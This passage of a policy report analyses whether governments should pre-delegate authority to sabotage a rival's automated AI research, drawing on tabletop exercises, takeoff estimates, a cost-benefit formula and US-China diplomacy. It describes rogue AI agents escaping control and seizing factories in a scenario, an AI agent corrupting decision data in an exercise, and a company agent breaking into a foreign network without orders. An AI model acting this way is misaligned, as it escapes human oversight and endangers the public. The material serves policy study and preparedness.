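RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, published in March 2026, comes closer. Participants faced a Chinese advantage in AI-enabled cyber operations, and favoured acquiring the rival model or disrupting it. Stealing a copy is espionage, the mildest step on most escalation ladders, and could narrow the gap even though China would keep its model. Disruption would deprive China of the model, at least for a while, but would probably reveal how the attackers got in. Both would require access to a well-guarded network, so the participants' preference is weak evidence that either was feasible.

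### An attack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario called Robot Insurgency to test how people respond when they don't know whom to blame. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, participants learn that the culprits are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

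Across four runs, the advice in the first turn depended on who participants thought was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | What would go wrong if the real cause was a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States might start a war with a country whose help it needed |
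| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Investigators would lose time, but the coalition would still be useful |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks | Nothing, as the suspicion would be correct |

Participants saw the first and third responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. If a commander with pre-delegated authority to retaliate against China for a major cyberattack had blamed China in the first week, the order to retaliate would have ruled out the best option for the second week.

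Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. This suggests that officials may not wait for better intelligence when what they have is doubtful.

They also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps suit pre-delegation much better than retaliation does, because officials can take them before they know the culprit and the steps mostly affect their own country. They would still need care, since participants doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without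 shutting down everything, or that it knew which infrastructure was most exposed.

In every run, participants said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand. They also wanted a detailed response plan, a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Their suggestions for striking back at the AI itself ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area.

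### When does an incident become a crisis?

European officials went further and asked for triggers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

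Criminals in the scenario use FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has funded and publicly backed, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. At first the government can pressure the developer, but it loses that leverage when a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety limits and that anyone can download.

Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. This conclusion is the best evidence from any of these exercises that senior officials see value in setting a threshold in advance.

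It does not show that they would want one for attacking a rival. Declaring a national crisis brings ministers together, frees up resources and gets agencies talking to each other. If the declaration is a mistake, the government can withdraw it the next day with some embarrassment. The officials were also trying to classify attacks on their own countries, and they could count those attacks. A rival's automated research would give them nothing similar to count, and each of the red lines proposed for it has serious problems of definition.

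The officials in the exercises also could not independently assess FlowGPT, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them, even though their own government had paid for the model. This problem would be worse with a foreign project. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

### Keeping up with an AI attacker

Military exercises have raised more questions about how much humans should be involved. The US Army invited executives from 14 technology companies, along with Cyber Command, to an exercise set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy's AI attacks repeatedly and adapts to the Army's defences. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation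 we're in?" He told Breaking Defense that commanders might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime.

Leaders did the opposite in the Cuban missile crisis, but they were holding back nuclear weapons, while the Army was defending its own networks against attacks that might be too fast for people to follow. An official could reasonably let software block an intruder within a second but refuse to let it attack a foreign laboratory.

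Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, distinguished between "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed", according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Pre-delegation is mainly meant to increase organizational speed by reducing the time a request spends moving between offices. It doesn't help an individual officer understand what an AI is doing any faster.

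In the CSIS exercise where members of Congress faced an AI agent playing China, the agent switched from disrupting systems to corrupting the data that people and software relied on to make decisions. An opponent with that ability could also feed false data to an automatic trigger, either to set it off or to stop it from firing.

One of the lawmakers, Michael McCaul, said that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, which he called "not very long, in my judgment" (Defense One, 2026). The exercise was about defending ports and supply chains, so it did not test what the participants would do if China took the lead.

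### When both sides sabotage

In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, according to Abecassis's essay on MAIM for MIRI. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but calls this a limited sample.

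The pattern is partly reassuring because covert sabotage settled into a stable routine instead of leading straight to war. But it also weakens the case for using sabotage to stop a breakthrough. Slowing both sides equally can even help the leader. Suppose one country is 12 months from superintelligence, its rival is 18 months away, and sabotage cuts the pace of both projects by a third. They would then need 18 and 27 months, so the leader's head start would grow from six months to nine.

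The rules or the person running such a game determine how much sabotage slows a project, so the results are weak evidence about what sabotage would do to a real laboratory. They are somewhat better evidence that people playing the two governments will readily try sabotage, although players can attack a nuclear power without fearing for their lives.

### How much can an exercise show?

Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the design fits that modest aim. Robot Insurgency's four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. RAND chose people partly for their knowledge of AI or interest in it, so they may take a warning about AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet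 would.

Members of a group influence each other, so those 50 people provide only four independent results. Even complete agreement among four groups proves little about how other groups would behave. If only 47% of all such groups would call cooperation with China vital, all four groups in a sample would still do so about 5% of the time. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the four runs were not exact repetitions. Other scenarios have larger samples, such as the one about AI-designed viruses in *Infinite Potential*, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten times with 119 participants.

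Repeating the exercises would not remove the limits of their scripts. Participants in Robot Insurgency learned who was responsible within two hours because that information was part of the second turn. Real officials might wait months to find out, or never find out. China also followed a script in the RAND scenarios, so participants could not frighten it into striking first. The exercises therefore cannot test the models in which two nervous rivals provoke each other.

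The format probably shaped some of the findings too. RAND designed the exercises to discover which capabilities and plans participants wished they had, and note-takers recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so it is not surprising that participants seemed to want more of both. The European officials' wish for thresholds deserves some of the same caution, because those exercises used the same method. The finding that the responses to China and to a rogue AI conflict is more convincing, because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

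Nobody knows whether the lack of real stakes makes participants more aggressive or less. They can recommend an attack without risking lives, but they are also rested, unafraid and under no pressure from voters or generals. RAND asks them to play their roles only lightly, so they don't have to defend a department's interests as a real secretary would.

Researchers could test pre-delegation more directly by giving half of the groups a commander with authority to disrupt a Chinese laboratory and making the other half ask the president. The alarm would turn out to be false in every run. If delegation raised the share of groups that attacked by mistake from 30% to 60%, researchers would need about 42 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 84 exercises is large, but RAND has already run more than that.

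## How much time would advance authority save, and at what risk?

Nobody has tested how much time advance authority would save, so the case for it still rests on estimates. One is the length of the response window, which runs from the start of a rival's fully automated research to the point when disruption could no longer keep the rival from a decisive strategic advantage. A two-year window would give a government time for its usual meetings, but in a two-week window even a commander who already had orders would probably be too late, because intelligence agencies might not have detected the research yet.

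### Days, months or years?

Hendrycks and Khoja credit Abecassis with the view that a recursion could take days to weeks, but Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives no such figure. Abecassis writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify and answer it, and worries mostly about the margin for error. A company can use the same AI systems to write ordinary software and to design their successors, so a state that waits for the recursion itself is reacting as late as possible.

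Hendrycks and Khoja put the length of a takeoff at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. Delaney also thinks a takeoff of that length would probably give China time to notice and respond. A much faster one might take China by surprise, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage, in which case China would have little reason to attack.

The calculation by Chan and colleagues supports a timescale of months rather than days, at least at first. They assume software quality initially takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, with the ninth taking only about 15 days.

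That result ignores possible shortages of computing power or data, treats better software as equivalent to more researchers, and assumes that *r*, the returns to research effort, stays above 1. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so progress in those subfields could fade instead. The estimates may be too high because computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, and extra chips may have produced some of the gains attributed to research. They may also be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

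Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. Labour can replace it fairly easily in their baseline model, but not in a version that accounts for experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Other forecasters expect slower progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulated the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and found a 26% chance that it would take less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chances at 30% and 60%, partly because the model omits the automation of chip design and production. If AI's research judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, the opposite of Chan and colleagues' pattern.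 The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in that model and notes that one of them could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This warning concerns when automation will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards, but Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusts the model even less on speed than on dates. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by November 2026 the group estimated that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

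*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to doubt the most explosive forecasts. It shows that progress cannot run off towards infinity unless the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. Generation time ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to months for training a new model and decades for replacing today's chip-making machines. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones stand still. If each generation took three months, a year would contain only four, but each could be a large jump that rivals did not foresee.

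Together, these estimates make a window of months to a few years more likely than one of days, but they do not rule out a final stretch in which a week or two would matter.

### What would nine days change?

Suppose a government needs 30 days to detect a recursion, 14 to assess the evidence, 10 to authorize a response and 5 to carry it out. The response finishes on day 59. If a commander already has the authority and needs one day to confirm that the conditions apply, it finishes on day 50.

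The nine days change the outcome only if the window closes between those two dates, since both responses would be too late for an earlier closing and in time for a later one. If the window is equally likely to close on any of the first 90 days, the chance that it closes during those nine days is 10%. If the same assumption covers the first 18 months, the chance falls to 1.6%.

Nine days matter more once progress has accelerated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, nine days would bring about three months of ordinary progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that nine days would cover 7% of the first doubling but about 60% of the ninth.

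The benefit also depends on which stage is slow. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | Detect | Assess | Authorize | Act | Total days | Total with one-day authorization | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 59 | 50 | 15% |
| Leaders cannot agree whether to risk a war | 30 | 14 | 45 | 5 | 94 | 50 | 47% |
| Inspectors work inside the laboratory | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 56% |
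| The rival hides its work well | 120 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 149 | 140 | 6% |
| The attackers have prepared nothing | 30 | 14 | 10 | 90 | 144 | 135 | 6% |

Authorization is the main delay when leaders are deadlocked or when inspectors raise the alarm almost immediately after a breakthrough. Both situations also give reasons to be wary of delegation. A deadlock probably means that the leader's advisers have serious doubts about the attack, and pre-delegation saves time by bypassing those doubts. If the rival has let inspectors into its laboratory, the government can contact the rival before deciding whether to attack.

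If the rival hides its work, detection takes up most of the response time, so advance authority hardly helps. Even in the starting example, halving the detection time would bring the response forward to day 44, six days earlier than pre-delegation would, without giving any subordinate advance permission to attack.

Leaders could also start their debate while analysts were still checking the evidence. If they did most of their debating during the 14 days of assessment and kept one day for a final decision, the government would finish on day 50, the same day as under pre-delegation, and the head of government would still make the decision.

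An automatic trigger could be faster than either. If it fired on detection and skipped both assessment and authorization, the response would finish on day 35. But the 14 days saved on assessment are when analysts would find most of the detectable false alarms.

### Are the saved days worth the risk?

Advance authority produces a benefit only in a year when a rival really breaks through and the saved time decides the outcome. It does harm in a year when someone uses it wrongly and a leader would have refused. It is worth having if

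*q* × *g* × *V* > *f* × *L*

where *q* is the yearly chance of a real breakthrough, *g* is the chance that the saved time decides the outcome, and *V* is the loss that acting in time averts. On the other side, *f* is the added yearly chance of a wrongful attack and *L* is what that attack would cost.

If *q* is 5%, *g* is 10% and *f* is 1%, the authority would make the difference about once in 200 years and cause a wrongful attack about once in 100 years. *V* would therefore have to be more than twice *L*.

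The 10% for *g* is generous because it assumes that the window closes at some point in the first 90 days and that the attack works. If half of attacks failed, *g* would be 5% and *V* would have to exceed four times *L*. If the window could close at any time in 18 months, *V* would have to be about 12 times *L* even if every attack succeeded.

The value of *f* depends mainly on how much evidence the order requires. In the earlier false-alarm illustration, a single indicator was wrong about once every four years. If a commander attacked each time and a leader would have refused each time, *f* would be about 24% and *V* would have to be nearly 50 times *L*. Requiring two fully independent indicators would reduce *f* to about 0.5%, and *V* would only have to equal *L*.

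The test leaves out the rival's reaction. A rival that knew about the authority might be deterred, which would lower *q*, or it might attack first, a harm the formula doesn't include.

### How long would sabotage delay a project?

*V* also depends on how long an attack delays the rival. If the rival recovers in two weeks, the attack prevents very little harm, however terrible the rival's success would be.

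According to the AI Futures Project figures that Gan reports, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. To catch up, an attacker would therefore have to halt the leader's work for about a year or disrupt it repeatedly. Advance authority would speed up only the first attack, because the head of government would then know about the crisis and could approve later attacks in person.

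Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across sites with different equipment and operators, and the operators could switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

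Hendrycks and Khoja think states could block a rival's supply of chips for months or years. This would stop the rival from expanding its computing capacity or replacing damaged equipment. It would do less against a recursion already running on chips the rival owns, since software improvements let the same chips do more.

Delaney suggests that China could delay the United States without doing much damage. If China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not trust the model with military work. But Delaney mentions a setback of years only for nuclear explosions high above the country, which would damage electronics across a wide area.

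An attack can also make the target more determined. Iraq kept working on nuclear weapons after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, and a state whose AI laboratory had been attacked would have similar reasons to continue its work in secret.

A delay would not necessarily make the rival's AI safer, either. In Gan's model of a regulated laboratory, safety research halves the risk of catastrophe about every 2.9 months if it gets all the computing power, so a six-month delay would allow two halvings. That rate comes from forecasters' judgements because nobody has measured it. Sabotage would also deprive safety researchers of the computers they needed, and a government in a hurry to recover would be unlikely to prioritise safety research afterwards.

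### Does the answer depend on the action?

| Action | What acting in time might gain | What a wrongful use might cost | *V* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Earlier warning, and perhaps a copy of the rival's methods | Expelled diplomats, lost sources, tighter security | 6 × *L* |
| Reversible cyber disruption | A pause of days or weeks | Lost access, retaliation in kind, possible escalation | 2 × *L* |
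| Physical strike | A delay of months or more | Deaths and possibly nuclear war | 2 × *L*, after subtracting the cost of retaliation |

Espionage has the highest threshold in the table but meets it most easily. The threshold assumes that standing permission to spy halves the detection time, which saves 15 days and raises *g* to 17%. It also assumes that agencies spy on a harmless project in an additional 5% of years. Such a mistake usually does so little harm that the benefit of almost any useful warning is more than six times as large. Espionage can also reduce *f* for every other action, because better intelligence exposes false alarms. Governments already give their agencies much of this authority.

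Reversible disruption is the hardest to judge. The best argument for delegating it is that a two-week pause would give the leader more than the ten days needed to decide on anything harsher. If the alarm was false, the laboratory could resume work with little lost. But a pause that short has a modest *V*, so the authority passes only if *L* is smaller still. For that, the attack must stay within its target and the rival must not read it as the start of something larger, and the attacker can't guarantee either.

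A physical strike risks retaliation even when the alarm is true. Suppose any strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres carries a 10% chance of nuclear war. *L* is then at least a tenth of the harm from such a war, and *V* falls by the same amount. At the starting values of *q*, *g* and *f*, the loss averted would have to be at least 30% as bad as nuclear war.

Someone might accept that if they expected the rival to conquer the country, but not if they agreed with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still protect it. Delaney similarly concludes that whether to favour sabotage depends partly on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be. The authority would add a nuclear risk of about one in 1,000 every year, even if no breakthrough ever came. It would save nine days, which leaders could also save by starting their debate earlier. On these figures, the risk of delegating a physical strike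 seems to outweigh the benefit.

### What if the stakes seem almost unlimited?

Suppose an adviser estimates that a rival's superintelligence would be 1,000 times worse than a wrongful attack. With *q* at 5% and *g* at 10%, an authority that caused nearly five wrongful attacks a year would pass the test. No sensible government would grant such an authority, which suggests that the estimate is wrong.

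One likely mistake is to raise *V* without also raising *L*. If superintelligence would decide which states survive, the rival will think so too, and may respond to a wrongful attack as a threat to its existence. *L* could then include the nuclear war that the adviser was treating as a lesser evil.

Another mistake is to treat the worst case as certain. A real breakthrough brings the full loss only if it leads to a decisive strategic advantage and the rival then uses that advantage to subjugate others. If each of these steps has a 20% chance, the adviser's 1,000 falls to 40. That is still large, but any authority that caused a wrongful attack more than once in five years would now fail the test.

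Leaders have faced arguments like the adviser's before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They use these cases to show that fear of a rival's growing power can lead people to consider extreme measures. The Soviet Union and China both built large nuclear arsenals, but neither came to dominate the world. A leader who followed a calculation with a big enough *V* would have attacked both.

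The same paper warns that officials who fear losing a race for superintelligence could accept a chance above 10% of losing control of it. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A leader willing to take a 10% risk with the country's own AI might not hesitate over a 1% chance of wrongly attacking another country's.

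Abecassis expects uncertainty about the stakes to push leaders towards either caution or worst-case thinking. The formula can't show which is right, because its other inputs are nearly as uncertain as *V*. If *q* is between 1% and 10%, *g* between 1.6% and 10%, and *f* between 0.5% and 24%, the required ratio of *V* to *L* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1,500. An official who wanted advance authority could therefore justify it with plausible numbers, as could a Chinese official planning for an American breakthrough.

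## Which safeguards or agreements could reduce the risk?

A government that grants advance authority despite these doubts can write the order so that mistakes do less harm. It can also try to gain time to decide, either by making itself less vulnerable to a rival's breakthrough or by agreeing with the rival on inspections and warnings.

### Safeguards in the order

The times in this table are illustrations.

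| Safeguard | Mistake it guards against | Time it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only defensive or reversible steps | Lasting damage after a false alarm | None | A short pause may achieve little, and the rival may not believe it is temporary |
| Require two officials to agree | Unauthorized escalation by one person | Hours | Both may believe the same wrong briefing |
| Require two sources, and have a reviewer confirm that they are independent | Agencies repeating each other's errors | About two days | The government responds to fewer real breakthroughs |
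| Set an expiry date | An order that outlives the facts behind it | None, if leaders renew it in time | Officials may rush to use it before it lapses |
| Require an immediate report to the head of government | Officials attacking while leaders negotiate | Minutes | The leader may have no better information than they do |
| Let the head of government recall the attack | An error that someone notices after the order | None | It works only until the damage is done |
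| Require a call to the rival before the next rung of the ladder | A rival mistaking a limited step for the start of a war | About a day | It reveals who was responsible, and the rival may lie |

Requiring officials to report an authorized attack to the head of government, who can recall it, offers the most protection relative to its drawbacks. In the earlier worked example, an attack took five days to carry out after someone authorized it, so the head of government could use that time to question the evidence without delaying the attack. Requiring a second official's approval helps less because, like coded locks on nuclear weapons, it can't stop an honest mistake that everyone shares.

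An expiry date creates less pressure to use an order before it expires if the head of government can renew it with a signature. The European governments could not renew the Iran sanctions snapback that way.

### A sample rule

An order for the case of the automated laboratory could combine all seven safeguards:

1. The order applies if two intelligence agencies conclude that AI systems at a named foreign project are designing and training their successors without human direction. A reviewer from outside both agencies must confirm that their sources are independent.
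2. The defence and foreign ministers may then jointly order a cyber disruption of up to 14 days. It must not destroy equipment or data, or cut off other users.
3. They must tell the head of government as soon as they sign, and the head of government can cancel the operation at any time.
4. Nobody may take a harsher step until the head of government has approved it and has spoken to the rival's leader, or spent a day trying to.
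5. The authority ends after one use or after 90 days, unless the head of government renews it.

Suppose the alarm is false. One agency has intercepted a message in which an executive boasts that the company's models now improve themselves. The second agency sees that the company has moved thousands of chips from customers to research, and agrees. If the reviewer finds that the second agency's analysts had already read the message, the order does not apply.

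If the reviewer misses the connection, the ministers will probably sign, and the head of government may believe the agencies too. The laboratory then loses up to two weeks of work on an ordinary training run. The compulsory call gives the rival a chance to show that people were directing the run, which would probably keep the mistake from leading to a missile strike. But if the rival's commanders had standing orders to retaliate, they might do so before the call.

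If the breakthrough is real, the disruption begins on day 52, compared with day 59 under the ordinary process. On the earlier figures, detection and assessment take 44 days, the reviewer takes two more, the ministers one and the attackers five. The safeguards use up two of the nine days that pre-delegation saved, and the pause lasts long enough for the head of government to decide what to do next.

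The remaining seven days are a modest gain. With the earlier starting values and two fully independent agencies, delegation would be justified only if the loss it averted were at least about 1.3 times the harm from a wrongful attack. If the agencies shared a tenth of their false alarms, the ratio would have to be about seven. Leaders who started their debate early and waited for the reviewer would also finish on day 52, without delegating anything.

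### Making it safer to wait

Mazarr would rather remove the reasons for a hurried attack. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but sees them as a base for further steps, which could include cooperation against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

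The rest of the strategy does not depend on China. The United States would gather more intelligence about foreign AI projects and invest enough in its own to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and wider society harder to cripple by dispersing and duplicating data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing people for disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

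The strategy depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would need testing and new products would need factories, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. Mazarr admits that a single profound threshold could change this. If Chan and colleagues are right about how quickly automated research could accelerate, leaders might face something close to such a threshold.

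Mazarr wants each government to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but also recommends hiding parts of the American AI industry. If China did the same, both governments would know less and false alarms would become more likely. A government would also have to give up the sample rule before it could honestly promise not to preempt.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy requires less of the rival. It aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without disaster, whatever course events take, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. If this worked, a rival's breakthrough would do less harm, which would weaken the case for granting authority in advance more directly than any safeguard in an order. But nobody knows what those weapons will be,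 and a defence that takes five years to build won't help if the breakthrough comes in two years.

### Inspections and chip records

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to show that technology alone cannot settle how much verification is enough.

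Daley outlines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did, and a joint technical body would compare these with lists of chips. If it found a discrepancy, inspectors could ask for limited access to the site. Cryptography might eventually make it possible to verify how chips had been used without revealing the training method. Both countries could keep developing AI and would give up only the chance to surprise each other.

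Even imperfect inspections could remove most false alarms. In the earlier illustration, only 18% of the service's 244 alarms were correct. Suppose inspectors could rule out 90% of the false ones, but a rival could hide from them 10% of the breakthroughs the service had detected. About 60 alarms would remain after inspection, and 67% of those would be correct. A false alarm would get past inspectors about once every 42 years, compared with one every four years without inspections. However, the government would miss 19% of real breakthroughs instead of 10%.

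Chip records would not show work done on undeclared chips or better methods that need less computation. They also might not show recursive self-improvement carried out through many experiments, each too small to declare. Other countries also host chips and cloud services, so an agreement between two governments would leave gaps.

Daley draws on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that prove compliance also expose weaknesses. The problem would be acute under MAIM, since records showing where a rival trains its models would reassure the other government but also show its saboteurs where to strike. A promise not to attack would therefore make inspections easier to accept.

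### A line to the other capital

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help the *Liberty*, a U.S. Navy ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war.

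A similar call could explain that a company's AI agents had broken into a foreign network without orders. But a hotline caller can only report what they know, and OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell Australia about its agent's break-in. The other side might also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when the American defence secretary tried to call him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

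The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Even a well-run channel for accidents would not oblige either government to tell the other about a breakthrough.

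### Where does diplomacy stand?

The US-China AI safety channel came out of President Xi's visit to Washington. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a dialogue on AI in November and a memorandum on preventing military crises. President Trump ruled out anything broader. According to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead and did not want to share its work. Others estimate a much shorter American lead. A leader who overestimates their country's lead will see less reason to bargain, and may be more alarmed if the rival suddenly catches up.

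Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)).

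If both governments keep to the Shenzhen understanding, neither could let software launch a missile strike on the other's data centres. But the understanding would not prevent pre-delegation, because a commander acting on standing orders is human. It might not cover a cyberattack either, since a government could say that disrupting one laboratory was not a major military operation. Neither government has announced a way to check what the other's software can do.

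According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

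The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development, which creates pressure for an agreed slowdown. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, the opposite of what Root's one-round game predicts. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible, which is roughly what followed.

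In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Chip restrictions are an obvious way to apply such pressure, and they are much safer than sabotage because a government can lift them. But they may be becoming less effective. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own.

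Britain is trying a broader approach. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
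- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Prompt reports and independent checks would give governments better evidence about each other's projects, but none of the four aims concerns how a state should respond to a rival's breakthrough. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that the effort needs the United States and China to join, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest this will be hard. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, adds that Britain faces internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

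### What happens to a state that cheats?

Critics could object that these agreements only postpone the question of how to respond to a rival. A state has little reason to keep a promise not to automate its research if it expects no penalty for doing so secretly. Daley's outline has the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, so they would again be committing to a response in advance.

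The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often inspectors catch it. If cheating is worth 40 points to a state and inspectors catch 80% of cheats, a penalty of more than 50 points is enough. If they catch only 40%, the penalty has to exceed 100 points. Good inspections let governments rely on milder penalties, such as export controls that return automatically after a confirmed breach, much as the Iran sanctions did. The accused state would have accepted the terms beforehand, and a joint body could examine the evidence, whereas under the sample rule the rival learns of the accusation only after the attack.

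Penalties such as export controls can deter a state from breaking an agreement only while the gains from cheating are limited. They will not deter a state that expects lasting dominance, and MIRI's draft treaty keeps force in reserve for such cases. The simplest penalty is for the other side to abandon the limits too, but this also fails here because the cheat may already be too far ahead to catch. A government that feared this would want a harsher response ready before it signed, and would have to decide who could order it and on what evidence.
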